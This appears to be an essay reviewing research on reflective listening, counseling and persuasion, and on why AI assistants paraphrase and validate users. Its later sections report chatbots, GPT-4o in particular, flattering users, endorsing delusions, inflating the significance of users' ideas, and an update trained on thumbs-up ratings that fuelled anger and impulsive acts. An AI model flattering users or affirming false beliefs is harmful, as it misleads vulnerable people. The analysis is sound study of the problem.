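Truax concluded that Rogers had unintentionally rewarded some kinds of talk. One client is weak evidence, and clients who are getting better may show more insight whatever the therapist does. Rogers may also have sounded more empathic when answering clear statements because they were easier to understand. But whatever caused the client to change, Rogers's responses varied with what the client said, even though he was the best-known advocate of not directing clients.

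Truax measured the manner of Rogers's replies more than their content, but a listener also has to choose which content to reflect. Suppose a client says, "My brother never calls, though he drove all night when I was in the hospital." A therapist could reflect the neglect or the devotion, and either reflection would be accurate and sound neutral. If this client behaves like the smokers, she will probably go on talking about whichever half she hears back. After an hour, she and the therapist may have a one-sided picture of the brother that neither intended.

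### Whether clients change

*The long view of meta-analysis* (Magill, Apodaca and colleagues, 2017) combined 36 studies with 3,025 participants to test the technical and relational hypotheses. It reported each link as a correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Sessions in which more of the counselor's behavior fitted the method had a slightly higher proportion of change talk (0.11), and clients with a higher proportion of change talk did slightly better afterward (0.16). If both links were causal and skilled counseling worked only through them, its effect on behavior would be about 0.02, the product of the two correlations.

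The amount of change talk, as opposed to its proportion, did not predict outcomes. More sustain talk was associated with worse outcomes (0.19). *Mechanisms of Motivational Interviewing for Antiretroviral Medication Adherence in People with HIV* notes as a further difficulty that counselors in the same meta-analysis who used more of the recommended techniques heard much more change talk, but also considerably more sustain talk. There was no support for the relational hypothesis.

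Sustain talk may therefore matter more than change talk. In trials in Goa, India, *Temporal pathways of change in two randomized controlled trials* linked better drinking outcomes to less sustain talk, but not to more change talk. In *Mechanisms of Action of Brief Alcohol Interventions Remain Largely Unknown*, Gaume, McCambridge and colleagues (2014) describe an experiment with American college drinkers. After a month, students who had a motivational interview were drinking less than students who had only an assessment, but those whose interview included an exercise in listing the pros and cons of changing showed no such advantage. Saying the cons aloud may have strengthened them. However, the fact that only one interview group beat the control group doesn't show that the two interview groups differed from each other, and both had reduced their risk by the end of the year.

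The most direct evidence on reflections themselves comes from *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2023), which combined 43 samples totaling 2,710 clients and found a correlation of about 0.02 between reflections and any measure of success. The correlation was −0.01 for what clients did in their next turn and 0.03 for how they were doing after therapy. Complex reflections did no better than simple ones. Correlations were somewhat higher for reflections of change talk (0.12) and summaries (0.15), but neither was statistically significant.

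The next-turn correlation in the meta-analysis could be −0.01 even though change talk followed 76% of reflections aimed at quitting, because most of the studies counted reflections of every kind together. If clients answer reflections about quitting with reasons to quit and reflections about smoking with reasons to smoke, the total will show little effect. Elliott and colleagues also entered a zero when a study reported only that a result was not significant, which would lower their average somewhat.

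Empathy has a better record than reflection. Elliott and colleagues cite a series of earlier meta-analyses in which therapists' empathy correlated 0.28 with how clients fared after therapy. This moderate correlation accounts for about 8% of the differences in clients' outcomes. Empathy may not be the cause, since clients who are improving may see their therapist as more understanding, and cooperative clients may be easier to understand.

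The gap between 0.28 and 0.02 probably arises because researchers measured different things. Ratings of empathy measure how well the therapist understood the client, whereas counts of reflections include poor ones. An assistant that reflects in every message would have a high count whether or not it had understood anything.

Neither figure shows how much good listening can help, because many studies compare counselors who have the same training and so vary little. Gaume and colleagues describe one study in which counselors averaged 6.92 out of 7 for empathy, which left little chance of finding that more empathy helped. A later study deliberately included 18 counselors ranging from beginners to experts. Young men who received highly rated interviews, with more complex reflections, did better than men who had no interview, but those who received poorly rated interviews did not.

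This research mostly measures behavior and symptoms, such as drinking, smoking and distress. These outcomes don't show whether clients' beliefs became more accurate, or whether clients became more confident in false beliefs.

### What keeps counselors in check

A therapist in the same room can often tell that a reflection is wrong from cues such as a sigh, which a text-based assistant can't hear. Elliott and colleagues describe a client they call Paula, who was talking about feelings of failure when her therapist offered a guess about her self-criticism. Paula fell silent, sighed heavily, waited almost nine seconds and then said "no". They argue that a therapist with the right training would have recognized the sigh as disagreement and tried again. They also advise therapists to sound more tentative the further a reflection goes beyond what the client has said.

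Training can improve empathy. *The Efficacy of Empathy Training* combined 18 randomized trials with 1,018 participants and found that trained people scored about 0.6 standard deviations higher on empathy than untrained people, a medium effect. Correcting for missing studies reduced the difference to 0.5. Elliott and colleagues caution that nobody knows whether such courses help clients, and that many courses have taught simplistic ideas that led therapists to use reflections indiscriminately.

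The vets found reflection easier to pick up than respect for the client's choice, which matters more to the method. After four or five hours of training, they reflected more and persuaded less, and farmers produced more change talk. But the vets did not significantly increase how often they affirmed farmers, sought their collaboration or stressed that the choice was theirs, and only 3 of the 14 reached "fair" on every measure.

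Supervision exists partly to catch this. The five therapists in the medication study had 32 hours of training and met monthly to review whether they were following the method. Even so, when patients said they planned to stop their medicine, therapists tended to argue with them, and one therapist mostly pursued his own agenda. A supervisor who hears the recording can point this out before the next session.

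Counselors also have a professional duty to act in the client's interest, and in many places a client can complain to a licensing board that can end a counselor's career. This limits what counselors may steer clients toward, though it doesn't make them neutral. The smokers had also joined a program explicitly meant to help them quit, so they knew what their coach wanted and could take that into account. Someone who asks an assistant whether to leave her husband hasn't agreed to any such goal. If the assistant mostly reflects what she says about his faults, she has no particular reason to suspect that it is leaving out other things she said.

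## What being listened to does to people's opinions

Outside therapy, psychologists can randomly assign people to a good or a poor listener, which the counseling researchers couldn't do. The speaker talks for ten or fifteen minutes about a tax or a court ruling, then answers questions about her opinion of it. In most of these experiments the listener offers no opinion, so any change in the speaker's opinion comes from talking and being heard.

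High-quality listening, as researchers use the term, includes reflection but is much broader. In *Listening to understand*, Itzchakov, Weinstein and colleagues (2024) divide it into attention, comprehension and a positive intention toward the speaker, and give accurate paraphrasing as one way to show comprehension. *The effects of listening on speaker and listener* (2024) adds validation, but its example, "thank you for sharing this with me", is closer to courtesy because it doesn't tell speakers that their feelings are understandable. In the experiments, the poor listeners are often just distracted, so most of the studies compare an attentive person with a less attentive one and can't isolate the effect of paraphrasing.

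### Knowing your opinion and thinking it right

Certainty about an opinion consists of attitude clarity, the sense of knowing what one's opinion is, and attitude correctness, the sense that it is the right opinion to have. Someone can be clear that he opposes a tax on junk food and still think the other side could be right. Earlier research found that people become clearer about an opinion by stating it repeatedly, and feel more correct when they learn that others agree. Feeling correct also makes people try to persuade others, while clarity only makes them more willing to say what they think. Either one makes a person harder to persuade, so added clarity has a drawback when the opinion is mistaken.

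In 2018 Guy Itzchakov, a psychologist who has led much of this research, published five experiments with three colleagues. They predicted that good listening would make people clearer about what their opinion was but no surer that it was correct. In the first experiment, 193 people thought of a colleague they disliked, then imagined discussing that colleague with a friend whom the researchers described as a good, middling or poor listener. People who imagined the good listener were clearer about their opinion of the colleague and, contrary to the prediction, surer that it was correct.

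The two measures were strongly correlated (0.67), so the researchers then adjusted each for the other. Among people who were equally clear about their opinions, those with the good listener and those with the poor one felt about equally correct, averaging 4.48 and 4.36. Among people who felt equally correct, those with the good listener were still clearer, averaging 4.83 compared with 4.40. The researchers concluded that good listening makes people clearer about their opinions but doesn't make them feel more correct.

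Adjusting for clarity tests only whether listening makes people feel more correct other than by making them clearer about their own views. Rain makes roads slippery by making them wet, so a comparison of equally wet roads would show no effect of rain. If talking to a good listener makes a woman clearer that she dislikes her colleague, and that clarity makes her surer that she is right to, the conversation has still made her surer.

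The other four experiments used live conversations, and their unadjusted results are more informative. The table gives the effects as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Experiment | Better listener | Worse listener | Speakers | Rise in clarity (*d*) | Rise in correctness (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
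| 2 | Social work graduate, listening as trained | Business student, listening as usual | 98 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| 3 | Undistracted student | Student facing five flickering screens | 102 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| 4 | Undistracted student | Student answering text messages | 112 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| 5 | Undistracted student | Student facing five flickering screens | 186 | 0.57 | 0.20 |

(For the text-message experiment the published effect on correctness is 0.34, but that is the raw difference in points on the scale. The test statistic printed beside it works out at 0.16.)

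None of the four rises in correctness is statistically significant alone, but together they are unlikely to be due to chance. Their average, weighted by the number of speakers, is about 0.26, roughly half the rise in clarity. Good listening probably makes people feel somewhat more correct, mainly because it makes their opinions clearer to them. After good listening, speakers were also more willing to share their opinions. Their wish to persuade others rose slightly in each of the three experiments that measured it, though never significantly.

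Perceived agreement doesn't seem to explain why the speakers felt more correct. In the second and fourth experiments, good listening made no significant difference to how much speakers thought the listener agreed with them. An assistant that tells users they are right would give them an additional reason for confidence.

The second experiment is the closest to counseling, because the better listeners had two years of practical training in listening to clients. Speakers discussed a ruling by Israel's Supreme Court that the military must return the bodies of suicide attackers to their families. But there were only three listeners of each kind, so the difference could be partly due to individual differences among those six people.

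All five experiments were about attitudes toward people and policies. A person can be clear that she opposes a policy and still doubt that she is right to. It is harder to be clear about a factual belief while doubting it, because a user who becomes clear that she thinks her new pill causes her dizziness has come to think that it does.

### Opinions with two sides

An opinion can become clearer without becoming more extreme. In four laboratory experiments, Itzchakov, Kluger and Castro (2017, *I Am Aware of My Inconsistencies but Can Tolerate Them*) found that people who had a good listener held less extreme opinions and saw more on both sides of the question. Psychologists call seeing both sides objective ambivalence, which means having favorable and unfavorable views of the same thing, whether or not this bothers the person.

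Ambivalence can be calculated from two ratings, one for the good points and one for the bad, each from 0 to 10. The score is the average of the two ratings minus the difference between them. Someone who rates a proposal 8 for its good points and 6 for its bad ones scores 7 − 2 = 5, while someone who rates it 8 and 0 scores 4 − 8 = −4. Extremity is the difference between the ratings, which is 2 for the first person and 8 for the second.

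Good listening also weakened the link between having mixed views and feeling torn. Speakers could see that a policy had drawbacks without being troubled by them. The researchers propose that a speaker who isn't worried about being judged has less need to defend a position and can admit what counts against it. Consistent with this explanation, the effect on ambivalence was stronger in people who were more socially anxious to begin with.

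Two of the 2018 experiments on clarity drew partly on data from this earlier work, so some of the same speakers came away with both a clearer idea of what they thought and a less one-sided view. This is fairly reassuring for anyone worried that being heard entrenches people, but it depends on the listener leaving the speaker free to go in either direction, which the smokers' coaches did not do.

Prejudice is a harder test, because people have more reason to be defensive about it. Itzchakov, Weinstein and colleagues (2020), in *Can high quality listening predict lower speakers' prejudiced attitudes?*, had people talk about their own prejudices, or consider scripted conversations, with listening of different quality. Across the studies, with 952 participants, good listening had these effects:

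| Outcome | Effect (*d*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Self-insight | 1.19 | 0.73 to 1.51 |
| Openness to change | 0.46 | 0.29 to 0.63 |
| Less prejudiced attitudes | 0.32 | 0.12 to 0.53 |

An effect of 0.32 means that about 63% of people with a good listener would express less prejudice than the average person in the comparison group. If listening had no effect, the figure would be 50%. The effect on self-insight, measured by speakers' own reports of having reflected more deeply on how they relate to the topic, was nearly four times as large. People who have been listened to well evidently feel that they have learned a lot about themselves, though they may not have.

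Unlike the studies above, *Listening to understand*, by Itzchakov and colleagues, tested listeners who the speakers knew disagreed with them. It reports four experiments, one with a video and three with live conversations. Good listening again made speakers' attitudes less extreme. It also made speakers feel closer to the listener and think that the listener's attitude was more like their own.

That last effect could be the speaker's mistake. She was right to see their opinions as closer if hers had moved toward the listener's, but if it had hardly moved, she may have mistaken courtesy for partial agreement, and people who think others agree with them feel more certain that they are right. The experiments also considered only the speaker's side and left out the natural back-and-forth of an argument, which the researchers list as a limitation.

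Moin (2025), in *Deep Listening Training to Bridge Divides*, studied conversations closer to those in ordinary life. Participants took six hours of listening training over three weeks and then talked with someone they strongly disagreed with. Compared with people still on the waiting list, they listened better, felt closer to their partners and showed some evidence of attitude change. Since the trained people were listening as well as speaking, the change could have come from what they heard rather than from being listened to.

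Good listening doesn't always change opinions. *Harmony in Political Discourse?* (Itzchakov, Navon and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, with 379, 269 and 741 participants, on conversations with supporters of an opposing party. In all three, good listening made people more open to those opponents but did not change their political attitudes. Participants only recalled a conversation, read about one, or watched a listener on video and imagined talking to him or her. Imagining a listener may not be enough to change a political opinion, although the video experiment in *Listening to understand* did find less extreme attitudes. Alternatively, opinions tied to a political party may be harder to change.

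### Canvassers who listen and tell stories

Political campaigners want to know whether listening helps them persuade voters, which is a separate question from what speakers conclude on their own. In deep canvassing, a canvasser asks a voter's opinion, listens without judging, and swaps personal stories with the voter. Organizers in Los Angeles developed the method after California voters banned gay marriage in 2008, according to The Assembly, a North Carolina news outlet. *Science* published a study reporting that the method had lasting effects, but the study turned out to be fraudulent after two graduate students, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, couldn't replicate it. They then ran their own experiment in Miami and found that conversations of about ten minutes did reduce prejudice against transgender people, with an effect of 0.16.

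Kalla and Broockman (2020), in *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation*, followed this with three larger experiments, in which 230 canvassers talked with 6,869 voters. The first was about unauthorized immigrants and took place before the 2018 midterm elections, when immigration was prominent in the news. The researchers randomly assigned voters to one of three visits:

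- **Full conversation.** The canvasser asked for the voter's view, told a story about an immigrant, and asked about a time when someone had shown the voter compassion. The canvasser listened to all of this without judging, and then corrected common misconceptions and argued for more welcoming policies.
- **Short conversation.** The canvasser left out the exchange of stories and the nonjudgmental listening that went with it, but kept the corrections and arguments.
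- **Placebo.** The canvasser talked for about a minute about something else.

The full conversation changed attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations, averaged over surveys that ran until about four and a half months later. The short one changed them by 0.02, which Kalla and Broockman could not distinguish from zero. An effect of 0.08 is small, and corresponds to a rise from 29% to 33% in the share of pro-immigrant policies that the average voter strongly supported. But the average includes people who opened the door and then declined to talk, and few campaign methods have any effect that lasts for months.

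These results don't show that listening persuades, because the full conversation added both stories and listening and lasted 11 minutes on average, compared with 5 for the short one. Kalla and Broockman say they can't isolate a mechanism. They had hoped that voters would talk themselves into a new view by drawing out what the stories implied, much as motivational interviewers hope for change talk, and canvassers reported that this seemed common.

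The second experiment, which was about transgender people, gave a reason to doubt that the voters' own talking caused the effect. Canvassers exchanged stories with voters in one version and only showed them a video of other people's stories in another, and both versions had an effect of 0.08. In the third experiment, canvassers and voters exchanged stories by telephone, and the effect was 0.04.

*Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* (Kalla and Broockman, 2023) separated kinds of storytelling that earlier studies had combined, and the evidence favored "perspective-getting", in which the voter hears about someone else's experience. Kalla told The Assembly that the canvasser's story matters most and has to be really good. But when organizers in Los Angeles called voters back months after a conversation, their leader, Dave Fleischer, found that "they remembered we were nice,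 and they remembered what they told us", but not the canvasser's story. People may be poor judges of what changed their minds, so a user could be wrong when she credits either an assistant's sympathy or its arguments with winning her over.

### The same story with and without good listening

In *Listen for a change?*, Santoro, Broockman and colleagues (2025) varied the story and the listening separately. Trained professional canvassers spoke by video for about ten minutes with 1,485 Americans about unauthorized immigration. The issue was whether unauthorized immigrants should qualify for the lower university tuition that states offer their residents, according to *Does Listening Really Change Minds?* (Hebrew University, 2025), a press release from one author's university.

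For each conversation, the researchers randomly decided whether the canvasser would tell a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and, separately, whether the canvasser would practice high-quality, nonjudgmental listening while the participant gave an opinion. Some conversations therefore had both, some had only the story, some had only the listening, and some had neither. If listening helps persuasion, the story should change more minds when the canvasser also listens well. The researchers preregistered the experiment, filing their plans before they saw the results, and surveyed participants immediately afterward and again five weeks later.

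The story reduced prejudice and changed opinions on policy for at least five weeks. It worked just as well without good listening.

Participants noticed the listening. Those who received it thought better of the canvasser, were less defensive and thought more about the issue. Researchers had expected listening to persuade people through these three changes, but the story was no more persuasive with listening than without it. This casts some doubt on the explanation in Itzchakov's experiments that good listening makes people less defensive and more reflective, which in turn changes their attitudes. Those experiments randomized only the listening, so they could not show that reduced defensiveness or greater reflection caused the change in attitude.

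The two sets of findings can both be true. Itzchakov's speakers mostly heard no argument, and they came to organize their own thoughts differently. The canvassers' participants heard a case for a specific policy. Being listened to might help a person see both sides of an issue without making her more receptive to a stranger's story.

Given this result, stories were probably responsible for most of the difference between the full and short conversations in the earlier canvassing, with listening adding little. Listening might matter more on doorsteps by keeping the conversation going, because a voter who feels judged can shut the door, whereas someone who has agreed to a video call will probably stay to hear the story anyway. Stories aren't certain to work, though, since Kalla and Broockman found no effect when they tried deep canvassing on abortion.

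For AI assistants, the experiment is the best evidence from human conversation that people can think better of a listener without being more persuaded by what the listener says next. Roni Porat, who led the research, said that the role of listening in changing minds "may be more limited than previously thought". But many Americans already have firm opinions about immigration, and nobody had asked the canvassers for advice. A user who asks an assistant about an unfamiliar medicine has fewer opinions of her own, and may depend much more on what she thinks of the assistant.

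### Repeating words and copying movements

Research on imitation tests whether people respond well simply to hearing their own words repeated. *Mimicry for money* (Van Baaren, 2003) tested this in restaurants. In the first experiment, a waitress repeated orders word for word to half her customers, and those customers left larger tips. ABC News' *Are You a Good Tipper?* put the difference at almost double. The second experiment compared both groups with the average tip before the study began. Customers whose orders the waitress repeated tipped more than this baseline, so the difference wasn't just due to the other customers feeling ignored.

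An obvious explanation is that customers were glad to know the waitress had their order right. In a later article, van Baaren compared exact repetition with two other ways of showing this, putting the order into the server's own words and writing it down in front of the customer. Exact repetition still earned the largest tips. The setting was the Netherlands, where restaurants add a service charge to the bill, so tips are a reasonable sign of how pleased customers were.

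The restaurant customers' preference for hearing their own words repeated is nearly the reverse of what counselors teach, which is to do more than repeat the client. A paraphrase is also better evidence of understanding, since a server can repeat a dish's name without knowing what it is. If users of assistants have the same preference, mirroring a user's wording could make her like the assistant more without giving her any more reason to think it had understood. However, ordering dinner is very different from describing a divorce, and someone who heard her own sentences repeated for half an hour would probably find it strange.

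Research on imitated movement has come closer to testing persuasion. In *Digital Chameleons* (2005), Bailenson and Yee had participants in virtual reality listen to a computer-controlled character presenting an argument. For some participants, the character copied their own head movements after a four-second delay. For the others, it replayed an earlier participant's head movements, so it still moved like a person but did not copy the listener. The copying character was more persuasive and received better ratings.

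Bailenson and Yee thought that this kind of imitation could become a tool for manipulation. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, quotes their warning that programs in online chat rooms and video games might imitate users "as frequently as their designers want". But the participants answered questions after hearing a single argument, so the experiment is much weaker evidence of lasting persuasion than the canvassing studies, which went back to people weeks or months later. A text-based assistant also can't copy a user's head movements, only their words. That makes it more like the waitress, and a larger tip doesn't show that a customer would believe what she said.

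## How often AI assistants reflect and validate, and why

ELIZA, one of the first chatbots, was written at MIT in the 1960s. It imitated a Rogerian therapist by repeating people's own words back to them. In *ELIZA* (1966), its creator, Weizenbaum, explained in detail how the program worked because he wanted readers to stop finding it impressive.

ELIZA scans a sentence for a keyword and tries the rules attached to that word. For "It seems that you hate me", the rule (0 YOU 0 ME), where 0 stands for any number of words, splits the sentence into four parts: "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". A second rule, (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU), puts the third part into a stock question, and the program prints "What makes you think I hate you". Neither rule depends on what "hate" means. If ELIZA finds no keyword, it prints a remark without content or returns to something the user typed earlier.

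In the sample conversation Weizenbaum published, 11 of ELIZA's 15 replies are questions and none gives advice. One of the other replies shows how mechanical reflection can go wrong. The user types that her boyfriend says she's depressed much of the time, and ELIZA answers that it is sorry to hear she is depressed. By dropping "He says", the reply presents the boyfriend's opinion as fact, and the user then agrees that it's true.

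Weizenbaum chose therapy because a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. A patient who mentions a long boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. According to Weizenbaum, this assumption helps the speaker keep a "sense of being heard and understood", which the speaker protects by crediting the listener with knowledge and insight. This was an observation, and he did not measure how many users felt that way.

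### Ten tactics and a template

In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) examined 3,265 AI replies and 1,290 human replies to people seeking support. They sorted the phrases in each reply into ten tactics: emotional expression ("I'm so sorry"), empowerment ("You've got this"), validation, information, paraphrasing, reappraisal (suggesting a new way to see the situation), self-disclosure, advice, assistance (offering to help) and questioning. Their "paraphrasing" includes guesses such as "You must be terrified", which a counselor would call a complex reflection. Their "validation" includes "You're not overreacting", which comes close to taking the person's side.

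In the first study, three models and 27 hired writers with degrees in psychology or related fields answered 101 Reddit posts about relationships, work, travel and mental health. The second study compared three newer models' replies to 1,000 posts with the top-voted comment on each post, provided that comment had at least 100 words. The table gives the share of each model's replies that contained a tactic at least once.

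| Model | Study | Paraphrasing | Validation | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1 | 100% | 90.1% | 96.0% |
| Llama 3.1 | 1 | 100% | 96.0% | 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5 | 1 | 97.0% | 90.1% | 99.0% |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 99.3% | 96.0% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.3 | 2 | 99.8% | 89.1% | 54.6% |
| Qwen3 | 2 | 95.2% | 94.6% | 81.0% |

The newer models gave less advice but paraphrased and validated about as often. The hired writers also paraphrased, in 91.0% of their replies. The Reddit commenters paraphrased less often, and 68.2% of them talked about their own lives, which the models in the first study never did.

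Those models also asked a question in only 1% to 11% of their replies, whereas ELIZA repeatedly prompted the user to say more. This may be partly because the researchers asked for a single complete reply, so the models had no second turn in which to use an answer.

The models also use their tactics in a predictable order. To describe it, Gueorguieva and colleagues gave each tactic a letter, wrote each reply as a string of letters, and searched for patterns using regular expressions, a notation for describing strings. Square brackets mean "any one of these letters", a plus sign means "one or more times", and a question mark means "once or not at all". For example, [PV]+ stands for any run of paraphrasing (P) and validation (V), such as P, VP or PVPV.

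One of the posts came from someone whose rage at a video game was leading to self-harm. GPT-4 Turbo's reply began as follows:

| Phrase | Tactic | Letter |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm really sorry to hear that" | Emotional expression | X |
| "you're experiencing this intense rage and frustration" | Paraphrasing | P |
| "It's understandable to" | Validation | V |
| "feel passionate about something you enjoy" | Paraphrasing | P |
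| "but it's concerning that" | Emotional expression | X |
| "it's leading to such extreme reactions and self-harm" | Paraphrasing | P |

This opening has the sequence XPVPXP. The shortest version of the template is X?[PV]+[XE]?[AIP]+, where E is empowerment, A is advice and I is information. The first X matches X?, PVP matches [PV]+, the second X matches [XE]?, and the last P starts the final group, which usually continues with advice. In this reply, six numbered suggestions came a little later, including time limits, deep breathing and seeing a therapist.

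The full template repeats the later groups and allows more validation and encouragement between pieces of advice. It matched 83% to 90% of the models' replies in the first study and 60% to 83% in the second, compared with 40.3% of the hired writers' replies and 6.4% of the Reddit comments. In the model replies it matched, the template covered 81% to 92% of the tactics.

These figures overstate how rigid the models are. The template allows seven of the ten tactics, in fairly loose groups. It excludes self-disclosure, questions and offers of personal help, so a comment that begins "I went through this last year" can't fit it. Much of the gap between models and Reddit commenters therefore exists because the commenters talk about themselves. The researchers also built the template from the first study's replies, so the second study is the fairer test.

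Another, simpler explanation for the near-universal paraphrasing is the first study's prompt, which told each model that it was a peer supporter and asked for "an appropriate and empathic response". The counts therefore show how models respond when asked for empathy, and ordinary questions probably get less of it. In the ELEPHANT benchmark, which used requests for advice, 72% of replies contained validation. The second study's labels are also imperfect. Another model assigned them, and when checked against human labels, it scored 0.74 out of 1 for marking the exact words of a paraphrase and 0.59 for validation. It may do better at the easier task of deciding whether a reply contains any validation.

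### Counts from other conversations

An interview about someone's working habits requires listening but little comforting. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) had a voice version of GPT-4o interview 15 students about their use of AI tools, with instructions to ask one question at a time and build on the answers. Of its 428 turns, 27.1% were bare acknowledgments such as "wow, that's interesting", and only 7.0% restated what the student had said. The second figure is probably too low, because the researchers gave each turn a single label and some turns they counted as questions also repeated part of the student's answer. Even so, the bot paraphrased far less than GPT-4o had in its replies to people in distress.

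In a small study, one student liked hearing the bot rephrase what they had said because it seemed to be listening, while two others complained about the stock phrases it kept repeating. These complaints fit what Rogers's critics disliked about parroting, but the evidence is only a few remarks.

The bot also mixed praise with endorsement. When one student described how companies might use AI to create data and train staff, it praised the answer by saying "Those are great examples". It then added that AI could speed up learning and improve accuracy, giving its own opinion on the question it was supposed to be asking about. When the student went on to list drawbacks, the bot said "you're right". Zhang and colleagues recommend that interviewing programs encourage people's effort without commenting on their opinions. None of the students called the habit disruptive, but one thought the bot had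 introduced a bias.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 391,562 messages in long conversations between chatbots, mostly GPT-4o, and 19 people who believe a chatbot harmed them. The chatbot summarized what the user had said to show understanding in 36.3% of its messages, and attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5%. The researchers noticed that it often did both together, rephrasing an idea, extending it a little, and telling the user that it had enormous implications. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), which draws on much the same logs, found that 28.6% of the chatbots' messages and 15.3% of the users' messages endorsed delusions.

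*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models by replaying parts of these conversations. Each model received a real conversation up to one of the user's messages and wrote the next reply, which another model then judged. The table shows how often some of the models did each of four things.

| Model | Reflective summary | Affirmation | Grand significance | Endorsing a delusion |
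|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 13.1% | 64.3% | 23.6% | 18.5% |
| GPT-4o | 21.7% | 88.6% | 45.1% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.0% | 61.7% | 6.7% | 1.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27.1% | 73.8% | 22.3% | 12.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.5% | 82.8% | 33.3% | 32.1% |
| Grok 4.20 | 33.6% | 76.6% | 49.1% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.8% | 31.1% | 10.5% | 9.0% |

From GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, endorsement of delusions almost disappeared while reflective summaries became more common, so a developer can evidently reduce one without reducing the other. Grok 4.20 summarized about as often as GPT-5.4 but endorsed delusions in most of the replies tested for this, so a high rate of reflection alone is a poor predictor of whether a model will agree with something false. Reflecting less doesn't make a model safe. Qwen3.5-9B summarized and affirmed the least, but when users talked of suicide it discouraged self-harm in only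 5.7% of replies, compared with 70.0% for GPT-5.4.

These percentages are not rates for everyday use, because the researchers chose conversations in which the original chatbot clearly showed the behavior. They used a different set of conversations for each column. In the set for reflective summaries, the original chatbots had summarized in 75.2% of their replies. GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies in the benchmark, did so in 21.7% when it answered the same messages again. Choosing extreme examples would produce a drop like this even if the model hadn't changed. The original chats may also have included memories or hidden instructions that the replay lacked.

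The judge also counted a summary only if it was very clear, scoring at least 9 out of 10. Gueorguieva and colleagues counted even a clause of paraphrasing, which partly explains why their figures are so much higher.

### Where the habit comes from

A language model is first trained to predict text that people have written, which includes plenty of sympathy. In the first study by Gueorguieva and colleagues, the models and the human writers favored the same tactics, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. But those writers had studied psychology and had been asked for their best empathic reply. The Reddit commenters are closer to the writing found on the internet, and their choice of tactics correlated at only 0.37 with that of the hired writers. If the models were imitating the average comment, they should have paraphrased less. Something after the initial training must have favored replying like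 a counselor, or at least taught models to do so when someone asks for empathy.

The most likely reason AI assistants reflect and validate is that they are trained on people's preferences. Developers show raters two answers to the same message and ask which is better. They use these choices to train a second program, called a reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. They then train the assistant to give answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behavior.

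This process can turn raters' mild preference into a near-universal habit. Suppose raters choose an answer that opens with validation 60% of the time when the two answers are otherwise equal, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. In the standard mathematical model of this training, the ideal result multiplies the assistant's original odds of opening with validation by 1.5 to the power of 1/β, where β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, the multiplier is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. An assistant that opened 30% of its replies with validation before training would do so in 96% of them afterward. Real training rarely reaches this ideal, and other qualities also affect the score.

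There is good evidence that people like the models' replies. Gueorguieva and colleagues had 500 people rate the first study's replies without knowing who wrote them. The models' replies averaged between 4.14 and 4.20 on a five-point empathy scale, while the human writers' replies averaged 3.71. The raters judged whole replies, so the difference could be due to polish or organization as much as to paraphrasing or validation. They also rated only empathy and appropriateness, so a reply could have given wrong advice without getting a lower empathy score.

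Developers can also directly instruct a model to be warm. In August 2025 OpenAI described changes meant to make ChatGPT more empathic, according to Moore and colleagues' paper on the chat logs. Such instructions can't be the whole explanation, because three model families from different companies learned much the same template. The GPT-4o replies in the template study also came through Microsoft's Azure service for programmers, so they didn't depend on the instructions that OpenAI gives ChatGPT.

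### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

The best-documented case of preference training going wrong is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025, and began to withdraw three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI explained what happened in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

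OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. The company believed that this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. These ratings reflect how users feel when they read a reply. Someone who is told she was right to quit her job may click thumbs-up long before she finds out whether quitting was the right decision.

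The usual checks didn't stop the release. The model did well on OpenAI's automated tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said its behavior felt slightly off, but none of the tests the company used to decide whether to launch was specifically for sycophancy. A trial that measured users' approval was unlikely to reveal the problem, since that approval was part of it.

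This is OpenAI's account of its own mistake, and the company changed several things at once, so the account doesn't prove that the thumbs-up signal was to blame. Withdrawing the update also didn't remove the model's tendency to affirm users, which was already present before the update. The GPT-4o version in DelusionEval, from five months earlier (November 2024), affirmed users in 88.6% of the replies tested for affirmation.

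### What developers have changed

One response was OpenAI's October 2025 rule against affirming ungrounded beliefs, which applies to cases like the man with the coded trash cans. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI reorganized its guidance around five values, including care as well as honesty and transparency. It also dropped much of its detailed style guidance, reasoning that more capable models need judgment in situations the instructions don't cover. How often a model validates users will then depend more on what it has learned about when validation is warranted, and less on rules about phrasing.

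Anthropic asks Claude to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic" in the guidance it published in January 2026, which it calls a constitution. Claude may choose what to emphasize and phrase things compassionately, but it should not mislead people or be deliberately vague. Under this guidance, Claude could give the grieving daughter the careful reply but should not tell her that there was nothing she could have done.

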